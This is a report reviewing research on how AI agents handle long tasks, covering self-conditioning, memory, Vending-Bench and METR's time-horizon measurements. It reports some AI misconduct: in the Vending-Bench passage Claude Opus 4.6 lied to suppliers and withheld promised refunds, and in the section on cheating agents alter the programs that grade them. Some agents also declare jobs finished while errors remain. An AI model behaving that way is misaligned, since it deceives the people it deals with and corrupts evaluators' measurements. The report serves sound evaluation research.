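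Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players avoid the fatigue and travel problems that the test was meant to pose. The ban makes sense for measuring broad learning, though in a laboratory a trick that solves the whole problem would count as a discovery. The perfect scores alone don't show whether Astra learned the trick from practice or spotted it in the card database on the first day.

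Of the 15 people recruited, 13 finished, and the best reached all 21 objectives. Astra and later leading models now score above the median human on average, but the comparison is still imperfect. Researchers can't reset a person's memory and start again, so the human learning score compares the last two playthroughs with the first two. Those first attempts didn't count towards the result, which may have made people less careful and exaggerated their improvement.

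An outside auditor, Generality Labs, thought the set-up might understate what agents can learn. It found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them, and it proposed making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because it considered keeping good notes part of the ability under test. Both positions are reasonable, since forced reorganisation would better measure the most an agent could learn, while the existing set-up measures what it learns unprompted.

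The results of Continual Learning Bench, which has 301 tasks in six sequences, complicate the case for notes. On the leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned an average reward of 0.196 with the plain history in its context and 0.132 with a notepad. GPT-5.4 scored 0.189 with the history, 0.148 with a commercial memory product called Mem0, and 0.104 with the notepad. But whether Mem0 appears to help GPT-5.4 depends on the measure, because on the leaderboard's separate measure of gain, Mem0 beat the plain history by 0.224 to 0.189.

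### Can notes stand in for lasting learning?

Many AI researchers regard the lack of continual learning as the main obstacle to automating skilled work. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews them, argued this in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He wrote that employees are valuable less for their raw intelligence than for the context they build up and the small improvements they make with practice, and that models don't improve in this way.

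Patel's analogy is learning the saxophone. A child tries to play, hears the result and adjusts. Suppose instead that the teacher sent each pupil away at the first mistake, wrote down what went wrong, and asked a new pupil to play well from the notes. No pupil would learn that way, however good the notes became. Patel had also seen a coding agent undo an optimisation they had worked hard to find together, because the summary of their session left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even less well outside software, where less of the work exists as text.

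Dou and colleagues take the opposite view of what learning requires, presenting learning from context as an alternative to continual learning through weight changes. Changing the weights takes a lot of computing power and can cause catastrophic forgetting, where new training damages old skills. A model that can absorb an unfamiliar body of knowledge from its context can specialise immediately without changing its weights. On this view, the model already has the reasoning skills and lacks only the facts of the case. Dou and colleagues concede that the models they tested could learn from context only in a rudimentary way.

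A long context alone probably won't be enough for projects like the two-week investigation. In EBR-bench, the harness summarises the history at 250,000 tokens, and agents reach that limit several times in one playthrough. Ten playthroughs therefore produce roughly five million tokens or more, which is several times the largest common window. The same task would take a person 20 to 40 hours. Keeping more history before summarising doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 scored 13 points higher when the harness summarised at 250,000 tokens than when it waited until the window was nearly full, while Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points lower.

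The case for sufficiency thus depends on whether an agent can record what it has learned in notes and summaries, and whether it can act on what is written. Epoch AI tested the second ability by giving agents an experienced player's strategy guide. At launch, the guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, and agents remained well below the expert, much like Patel's saxophone pupils, who played badly despite written instructions. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, but agents need less skill of their own to follow such instructions.

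The newer results favour Dou. With its weights fixed, Opus 5.5 gained five objectives by using its own notes, only months after models had gained nothing from notes. The strong form of Patel's objection, that agents can't improve through notes at all, therefore no longer holds. The objection may still hold for skills that are hard to put into words. For example, neither a card game nor a puzzle with fixed rules tests whether notes help an agent judge which of two plausible experiments should get the next week of computing time.

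EBR-bench can't settle the rest of the dispute, because every agent in it has fixed weights. A fairer test would give two copies of a model the same ten playthroughs, let one keep notes and train the other on the records, and then have both play a version of the game with some rules changed.

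## Experiments with agents on tasks of increasing length

An agent working on a long task writes much of the text in its context, whereas researchers wrote the text used in the experiments on long inputs. The agent's commands, notes and conclusions, including any mistakes, influence its later actions. If it misreads a chart early in the task, it may base the rest of its work on the wrong conclusion.

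An agent that does well on short tasks and badly on long ones may have planned poorly, lacked a fact it needed, or made mistakes while carrying out a good plan. The simplest way to study mistakes in execution is to give the agent the plan and the facts.

### Carrying out a ready-made plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this with a running total. The model gets a dictionary that gives each of many five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to the total:

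$$S_t = S_{t-1} + D[k_t],$$

where $k_t$ is the word at turn $t$ and $D[k_t]$ is its number. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. If the total should be 52 but the model has written 51, and the next word is worth 5, then 56 is a correct turn. An early slip therefore doesn't automatically spoil the later scores.

The first tests used open Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models made it through more turns before a mistake, although the task needs no knowledge that the smaller ones lack.

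### Self-conditioning

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, either because the history grew longer or because it contained more errors, or both. To separate the two possible causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was equally long each time, so any difference came from the errors.

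Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more wrong answers. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. Larger models overcame the effect of length but not self-conditioning. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but got worse as the number of errors in the history increased.

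Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning has the same origin as learning from examples in context. A model trained to predict likely text continues the pattern it finds, whether the text contains good examples or wrong sums. If so, the tendency that helps an agent learn the rules of a new game could also lead it to keep making mistakes once it has made some. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation.

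If one mistake ruins a task, self-conditioning can't lower the success rate, because the run has already failed. It hurts performance on tasks where mistakes can still be corrected, which include most research.

### How far reasoning helps

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, and their reasoning never referred back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible causes. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers rather than likely ones, or removing their earlier reasoning from the context before each turn may help. Ordinary models told to think step by step still got worse as errors accumulated, so written reasoning alone did not prevent self-conditioning.

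The running total needs only one new addition per turn, and a wrong argument may be harder to ignore than a wrong number. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem with an incorrect solution and told them to check the solution before writing their own. On four sets of competition mathematics, one wrong draft lowered the score of the open model GPT-OSS-20B by 27 to 38 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost 4 to 24 points, although it belongs to the family that had seemed immune.

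GPT-5 lost at most about six points, and Gemini 3 Pro lost less than four. Each lost nothing on at least one set, though the sets differed. For most models and tasks, stating plainly that the draft was wrong didn't restore the original score. In a number puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, new attempts also resembled the wrong draft more than attempts made from scratch did.

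These experiments tested single answers to small sets of hard problems, and the drafts came from other models. Still, a research agent's history contains failed hypotheses and the reasoning behind them, so it probably resembles the drafts more than a list of totals. The best reasoning models of 2025 seem fairly resistant to wrong drafts, but neither study tested them on a long history of their own errors. Sinha and colleagues tested GPT-5 only on how many additions it could do in a single turn. It did 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4.

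They also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. They admit that such judgements are subjective, and an agent may also repeat a failed action because it cannot come up with a better one.

### When the record and the world disagree

In the running-total task, models lasted much longer when old turns were deleted and they saw only the most recent ones, because the latest total contains everything they need. But an agent's mistakes also change files and databases, and deleting the mistakes from its history doesn't undo those changes.

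Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's history disagrees with the state of the world in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. Their agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. The researchers paused 319 runs after the agent had saved a wrong value. They then edited the history and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. In every version, they left the wrong value in the grid.

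| History given to the new agent | Share of the next few entries it got right |
|---|---|
| Original record | 50% |
| Record altered to show the agent saving the correct value | 44% |
| Original record plus a note with no information | 51% |
| Original record plus a truthful note with the error and the correct value | 66% |

The second and fourth histories both contain the correct value, so its presence alone can't explain the results. Agents may use their history as a list of what remains to be done and leave alone anything it shows as finished, or they may give extra weight to a user's note. Most runs used all 24 steps, so some agents might have found the error with more steps.

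In a second experiment, the researchers varied the confirmation message after a database change and whether the change had really happened. When the change had not happened, a false success message reduced the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When it had, a true success message raised the share from 38% to 49%. In six of the eight models tested, the effect of the message clearly depended on whether the change had happened.

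Such mismatches also arise without any tampering. The frozen grids came from 1,350 runs, and agents declared the job finished in 1,074 of them. In 393 of those 1,074, the plan still contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as saved. An agent could easily mistake that message for confirmation that the value was right.

A harness that summarises old work should keep errors, including failures like the crashed run in the arithmetic example, in the summary until the agent has repaired them.

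Agents also recover from some errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors in which the agent had recovered from the first. Agents recovered from 56.8% of the second errors overall, 76.0% when both errors were of the same type, and 47.5% when the types differed. The gap suggests learning within a run, but it could also arise because some types of error are easier to repair.

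### More steps or more text

A longer run has more steps and more text. Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* tries to separate their effects, using nine models and 10,664 runs. In three of its four tasks, the model follows a stream of short instructions to update account balances, track a variable through a series of assignments, or edit a string. In the fourth, it follows a chain of links by calling a tool at each one, and can't see the next link in advance.

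The $p^n$ curve from the theory section fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, accuracy held up and then dropped suddenly. For the first three tasks, Mittal also presented the same instructions in three ways.

| Arrangement | What the model received | Change in log-odds of success per doubling of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | One instruction per turn, with the full history | −0.44 |
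| Compressed | One instruction per turn, with recent history and a carried-over state | −0.69 |
| Padded | All the instructions in one prompt | −0.40 |

A slope of −0.44 means the odds of success fall by about a third each time the number of steps doubles. At −0.69, they fall by half. Success started lower but fell at almost the same rate when all the instructions came in one prompt. The back-and-forth between model and user therefore doesn't explain the decline. Shortening the context made the decline steeper. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters more than the length of the context.

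That holds for these tasks, but it doesn't show that length is harmless. Compression removes some of the model's earlier work as well as text, and losing that work may itself cause errors. The runs in this comparison also had at most 32 short instructions, which is probably far too little text for length to do much damage. Du and colleagues found large losses from length alone in small models, but they used up to 30,000 tokens of filler.

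The results also seem to conflict with those of Sinha and colleagues, who found that a shorter history helped, probably because the harness cut different information. In their task, a model needs only the latest running total from the history to do the next addition, while a ledger with several accounts or a chain of edits can depend on more than the last few turns.

Success rates fell most steeply on the chain of links. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time at two and four links, 67% of the time at eight and 27% at 16. GPT-4o-mini fell from 100% at four links to 7% at 16. Across long runs in general, accuracy per step dropped from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. This drop is consistent with self-conditioning, but a single early error could also produce it if a step counts as wrong whenever it starts from a wrong balance.

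Mittal's forecasts for other benchmarks need more caution. The paper gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success at eight steps, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%. The 42% could be an average over tasks with very different reliabilities, in which case 0.61 is of little use for predicting success on any one of them. The study's three commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were all small and already old.

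### Long for a person, short for an agent

The number of steps also explains a result that human working time does not. For *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built 396 tasks, with 33 at each of four lengths in each of three fields. They ran ten open models three times per task in each of two harnesses, completing 23,392 runs. The scores below give partial credit for finished subtasks, so a score of 0.44 doesn't mean that agents completed 44% of the tasks.

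| Field | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The task times are estimates of how long a person would take. Because a model reads quickly, a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. A time horizon measured in human hours therefore depends heavily on which tasks an evaluator includes.

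On average, the ten models fully completed 76% of the shortest tasks and 52% of the longest. Their ranking also changed with task length. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B completed 75% and 76% of the shortest tasks, but 55% and 34% of the longest, a gap larger than the margins of error. The paper also highlights GLM-4.5 Air's fall from first place to fourth. This result is less certain because the model's score on short tasks is 94.9% in one table, which puts it first, and 91% in another, which puts it behind three other models.

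Khanal and colleagues also report that the best models' results varied much more on long tasks than on short ones, and treat this as a mark of capability. Most of this increase follows from the models' success rates. A pass-or-fail result with success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 93.3% on the two shorter groups to 83.2% on the two longer ones. Those rates alone imply that the variance grew by a factor of 2.2, and the reported factor is 2.5.

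Their measure of "meltdown" has a more serious problem. They look at the last five tool calls and calculate the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of calls that went to tool $i$. They flag a run if the entropy rises above 1.711 bits. With five calls, that requires at least four different tools. An agent that searches the web, opens a page, writes a file and runs it could trigger the alarm, while one stuck repeating the same call would score zero. DeepSeek V3 had the highest meltdown rate, 19% of its longest tasks, but this may partly reflect normal, varied work.

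The study includes no closed models, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning in the Qwen3 models. Even so, its best models completed about 80% of the longest tasks. The steep average declines come mainly from the weaker models and are not good estimates for Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

### Where and why runs break down

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures a task's length by the fewest useful actions an ideal agent would need. In the paper's example, finding and buying a pair of headphones takes eight. An easy task therefore doesn't count as long just because an agent takes 50 actions by repeatedly failing at one step. The paper's benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks by adding necessary steps in the middle or by joining several tasks together.

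GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were tested on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Their success rates usually held steady or declined slowly as tasks got longer, then fell sharply. The drop came after only a slight increase in length on website tasks, and later on operating-system and database tasks. These results show that an agent's limit in one kind of work is a poor guide to its limit in another. They don't rank the fields by difficulty, because one added level of length can mean a different number of actions in each field.

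The researchers then sorted failures into seven types.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A page loads slowly and the agent acts on the wrong user's profile |
| Instruction | The agent ignores the word "except" and changes every file |
| Planning | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished copying the data |
| Accumulated error | An early table includes deleted records, and every later analysis reuses it |
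| False assumption | The agent assumes that every table records a creation date |
| Forgetting | The agent buys a refurbished item although "new only" is still in its context |
| Memory limit | The harness has dropped figures that the agent now needs |

A larger context window could help when the harness has dropped the figures, but not when the agent overlooks an instruction it can still read. Wang and colleagues call the second failure "catastrophic forgetting", a term that usually refers to new training damaging what a model learned earlier. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a similar pattern in software agents, which reread files, repeated failed tool calls and wrote redundant summaries as conversations grew.

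Wang and colleagues attribute 72.5% of failures to the first four types, which they classify as problems of execution, and 27.5% to the other three, which they classify as limits of the agent's design. A model sorted the failures. On 40 failed runs, its agreement with a human annotator was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two human experts agreed with each other less, at 0.61, so the boundaries between types are unclear. One run can also fail in several ways, as when an agent forgets a constraint and then makes a plan that violates it.

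The study concludes that larger models alone probably won't solve these problems, and that agents need better planning and memory. The failure types make that plausible. But the published performance curves cover only two models, neither among the leading models of 2026, so they can't show how much each kind of failure would decrease with better models.

### Memory that gets in the way

Memory did not help any model in *Beyond pass@1*, even though it is an obvious remedy for forgetting. The second harness let agents save notes and showed them those notes at every turn. On tasks longer than half an hour, six of the ten models scored lower with the notes and four scored about the same. Kimi K2.5's score fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.71. The paper's claim that memory "universally" hurt is therefore too strong.

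Khanal and colleagues blame the overhead of taking notes. Each note uses up one of the agent's limited steps, and the accumulated notes take up context. The agents also still had the conversation history, so the notes mostly repeated it. The experiment is therefore a poor test of memory for projects that outgrow the context window, where notes may be the only record left.

Stored lessons from earlier tasks can also mislead an agent. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) found that agents, especially smaller ones, sometimes did better when researchers altered or removed these lessons. The study also examined shopping tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed without stored lessons but failed with them. The lessons distracted the agent in 45% of these cases, it relied on them too much in 32%, and it jumped to a conclusion in 23%.

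In other experiments, memory helped. It reduced the losses in *LOCA-bench*, and Claude Opus 5.5 improved at Epoch AI's card game by using its own notes. The benefit seems to depend on whether the notes contain information the agent would otherwise lose, and whether the model can detect when a note no longer applies. An evaluator who tries only one memory system could therefore easily underestimate the agent's abilities.

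### Running a simulated business

Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, combines many of these difficulties in one job. An agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Each task is easy, but a full run covers months of simulated time and can use more than 20 million tokens.

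Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human tester. In its worst run it ended with $476, less than it had started with. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, often after the model misread a delivery date or forgot an order. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, found that the daily fee continued, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

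Agents rarely recovered from such episodes, as expected from self-conditioning. The breakdowns also had no clear link to when the context window filled up. Backlund and Petersson took this as evidence that memory limits were not the cause, which fits Mittal's later emphasis on steps over length.

The successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and scores models by their final bank balance. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about $5,000 and Gemini 3 Pro about $5,500. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Unlike most of the models in the step-by-step experiments, these were among the strongest of their time. They kept a business profitable for far longer than the early agents could.

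However, a higher balance can have several causes. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers and kept money it had promised to refund, so some of its profit came from dishonesty. An average balance also doesn't show how often runs collapse, which matters more to anyone considering leaving an agent unsupervised for a year. Evaluators would learn more about collapses from the worst runs.

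## Autonomy tests compared with human work

The experiments in the previous section measured task length in instructions, tool calls or simulated months. A laboratory needs to compare agents with people to learn how much of a researcher's work an agent could take over. The simplest way is to give both the same tasks.

METR's time horizon compares AI with human work on tasks of very different sizes. Models soon master most benchmarks, and scores on the harder benchmarks that replace them don't continue the old trend. Human working time provides a common scale, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. METR's 2025 paper could therefore put 66 software tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds on the same chart as RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

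### From human times to a horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful testers' times. If one tester finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long ($\sqrt{1 \times 4}$). A third tester who gives up after six hours doesn't affect the figure. When METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took to do the task while checking it for faults.

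METR then tries the model on a small development set, chooses a harness that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to its ability. After that, it runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. Keeping the two sets apart makes it less likely that a good score comes from tuning the harness to particular problems.

Each task $i$ now has a human time $t_i$ and a success rate $s_i$. METR fits the curve from the theory section, $S(t) = 1/(1+(t/h)^{\beta})$, by logistic regression. In its basic form, this means choosing the $h$ and $\beta$ that maximise

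$$\sum_i w_i\left[s_i \ln S(t_i) + (1-s_i)\ln\bigl(1-S(t_i)\bigr)\right],$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of the task. The fitted $h$ is the 50% horizon. An agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of four hours, with $\beta = 1$. METR repeats the fit on many random resamples of the data to get a confidence interval.

The human testers are skilled but new to the task. Most went to one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience. But an employee doing similar work can also draw on earlier conversations, unwritten habits and code they already know. METR therefore recommends treating a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

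This limits what the horizon can show about long-context reasoning and in-context adaptation. It compares an agent with a newcomer, so it largely leaves out the advantage a researcher gains from two weeks on the same project. An agent could match the newcomer on every task and still be much worse than the researcher at using a long history.

### The update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A METR researcher had already predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the evaluation team might struggle to build similar software tasks long enough to measure agents through the end of the year.

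Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next major update on 20 November. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. METR now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so a model released $m$ months after one with horizon $h_0$ would be expected to have a horizon of

$$h(m) = h_0 \cdot 2^{m/3.6}.$$

That is a tenfold increase in a year. The seven-month doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025 gives a little over a threefold increase per year. At the new rate, a 12-hour horizon in February would become about 68 hours by November, well beyond anything the old suite could measure.

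The new doubling time is close to the four months that Newsroom America gives for the earlier chart, so adding longer tasks has not revealed a slowdown. But the human baseline gets weaker as tasks get longer. Few people will spend several weeks on a test, so evaluators probably have to rely more on estimated human times for the tasks that matter most for leading models.

Scores for individual models were already imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. The confidence interval was so wide that this apparent sudden acceleration could have been a statistical accident. Lee reports that METR's David Rein insisted the group's warnings about noise were meant seriously.

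The update also tests models' judgement in designing new AI evaluations. Accounts differ on how badly the models did. Some describe designs as "borderline-useful", while according to Newsroom America's summary, METR staff found none of them useful. These accounts are compatible if "borderline" means just short of useful, but "useless" is probably too strong.

How poor this result is depends on how many human proposals the same researchers would have accepted. Another task, which allows a more direct comparison, had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the failures, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

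### Why the trend is firmer than the scores

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may come from only a few people. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons with the uncertainty in these times included, to see how much it matters. This is a blog post by a pseudonymous author who used AI to write nearly all the code, but the code is public and the main result is easy to understand.

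The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. If METR's testers were systematically slower or faster than typical experts, by about as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. A reported horizon of 12 hours could then really be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

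An error of this kind doesn't change the growth trend because it affects every model equally. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is also twice as long, but horizons still double in the same amount of time. Only an error that changes with task length can affect the growth rate. For example, METR may have assigned its best testers to the hardest tasks. Their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert, so recent models' horizons would be too low and growth would seem slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

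Leaving out failed human attempts also lowers the measured time horizons. Suppose two testers finish a task in three hours and four others give up. METR's method counts this as a three-hour task, although most professionals couldn't do it in that time. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

Even perfect human times wouldn't make every doubling of task length equally hard for a model. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is flat between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth in the easier range could therefore look like an acceleration in ability.

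### Cheating and token budgets

An evaluator's decisions about the agent can change a score much more than errors in the human completion times can. Some agents cheat, for instance by altering the program that grades them instead of doing the task. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review those runs and decide how to score them.

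Evaluators can count a run in which the agent cheated as a failure, exclude it, or count it as a success. If an agent succeeds honestly in two of six attempts, cheats in two and fails in two, its success rate under these rules is 33%, 50% or 67%, respectively. In METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

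The shape of the curve explains much of this enormous range. At task length $t$, the odds of success on METR's curve are $(h/t)^{\beta}$. If a scoring rule multiplies the odds by $k$ at every length, it changes the horizon from $h$ to

$$h' = k^{1/\beta}\,h.$$

At $\beta = 0.6$, roughly the value for Opus 4.6, tripling the odds of success makes the horizon more than six times as long. This would lengthen an 11.3-hour horizon to about 71 hours, even though tripling the odds raises a 50% success rate only to 75%. Sol's curve may have a different slope, and Sol may cheat more on long tasks, but the calculation shows how a moderate disagreement about scoring can produce a very large difference in the estimated horizon.

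The two higher figures also lie far beyond the longest tasks in the old suite, so they depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. The lowest figure is the best guide to the work Sol completed honestly. It may understate what Sol could have done if cheating had been impossible, because a run in which Sol took a shortcut doesn't show whether it could have solved the task without one.

Token limits raise a similar difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that horizons were much longer when agents could use 50 million tokens than when they could use 2.5 million. An agent halfway through a sound solution when it reaches the limit gets the same score as one that never understood the task. METR checks whether its agents had enough tokens, but how many are enough depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company deciding whether to hire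 people or run agents might set the limit where the tokens would cost as much as human labour. An evaluator worried about a well-funded actor should set it much higher.

For long projects, a low token limit may hide abilities that evaluators want to observe. An agent can't show that it learns from its tenth experiment if it runs out of tokens after the third. Reporting success at several token limits would show whether the agent keeps improving as it uses more tokens.

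Changes to the tasks also affect scores. METR's page lists GPT-5's horizon as about two hours and 17 minutes, while Lee, writing after METR had enlarged the task suite, gives three hours. The chart also omits some models. METR has limited staff, and in mid-2026 it had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### Research on a fixed budget

A time horizon is based on whether an agent finishes tasks, but research rarely has a clear end point. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, instead measures how much people and agents improve a weak starting solution to one of seven research engineering problems. For the comparison, 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

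With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents produced and tested ideas much faster, but the experts gained more from extra time. This may be because they learned from their early results, which is the human equivalent of in-context adaptation.

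The 32-hour figures are weaker evidence for this explanation. RE-Bench reached that budget by combining several separate attempts and keeping the best, so no expert worked on one problem for 32 hours. The change between two and eight hours is more informative because people were continuing the same work. The agents used models from 2024, so the results are now mainly useful as history, but whether agents can turn more time into better research is still a good question.

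METR has since proposed measuring this in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the researchers only below that budget. The budget includes computing power for experiments as well as wages or the cost of running the model.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods suggested that a 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor at $150 an hour.

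If an agent achieves a speed-up of $g(B)$ per cent on a budget of $B$ dollars, its expenditure horizon $B^*$ is the point where

$$g(B^*) = \frac{B^*}{2500}.$$

Six models worked separately on the contest's record of March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Careful checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5%. METR estimates that human researchers would have achieved about 4% with $10,000, so even the best agent made poor use of a large budget.

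The human cost is very uncertain, and the result depends heavily on it. If people really need $5,000 for each 1%, an agent's horizon at least doubles, because the agent then matches human work at every budget up to twice the old horizon. The comparison could also be unfair to the agents. They began with a program that was already highly optimised, so the 16-hour figure is too low for the remaining work if it includes many easier early steps.

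The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. He praised one clever low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5. Human contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so choosing better experiments could save a lot of money. None of the six models belongs to the newest generation, and The Decoder notes that newer ones could change the results.

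In a laboratory, people and agents usually work together, so METR is also developing a way to measure how much a model helps its user. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, listed among METR's research notes for 30 November 2026, describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Random assignment reduces the chance that one model appears more helpful only because better researchers chose it. But this design compares only the two models, so it can't show how much more people accomplish with either one than without AI.

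### When experts judge the result

Most research lacks an objective score like the speedrun's. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents couldn't repeat the papers' findings from training data.

Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering in both cases. The papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome, so the failure is less likely to be specific to one model.

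The case studies suggest that an agent can carry out a long technical project without producing a result that experts accept. Evaluators who tested only the engineering would probably have concluded that these agents were close to doing research alone. METR separately found something similar on its own tasks, where agents' performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test.

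Two case studies can't establish how often agents fail this way. The original authors know the problem well, but they may also hold a newcomer to a standard that many human researchers wouldn't meet. A larger study could ask reviewers to judge work by agents and by people new to the question, without knowing who produced which.

### Is a 50% success rate too low?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the care METR had put into its tasks and technical paper, but thought it had left the paper's qualifications out of its blog and social media posts. He also objected to the chart, partly because a 50% success rate is a poor measure of whether anyone can rely on a model.

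METR answers that its 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate, and it expects the same of higher success rates. This reasonably defends the trend, but it doesn't answer Marcus's point about reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model set a record with a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, while its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'.

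Whether a 50% success rate is too low depends on how easily someone can pick out the successes, and a laboratory searching for a faster training method may be able to do this easily. Marcus's objection is therefore strong against using the chart to predict which jobs AI will take over, but weaker against using it as an early warning about AI research.

Marcus also doubted that the time people need for a task is a good measure of how hard it is for a machine. One of METR's tasks, which involves matching payments across currencies and time zones, took people an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. Much of that time could go into reading the 3,000-word specification and typing code, which a model does quickly. Difficulty for models changes little across tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, which supports Marcus, but outside that range it rises fairly steadily with human time. The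 measure is therefore cruder than the chart suggests, but still useful.

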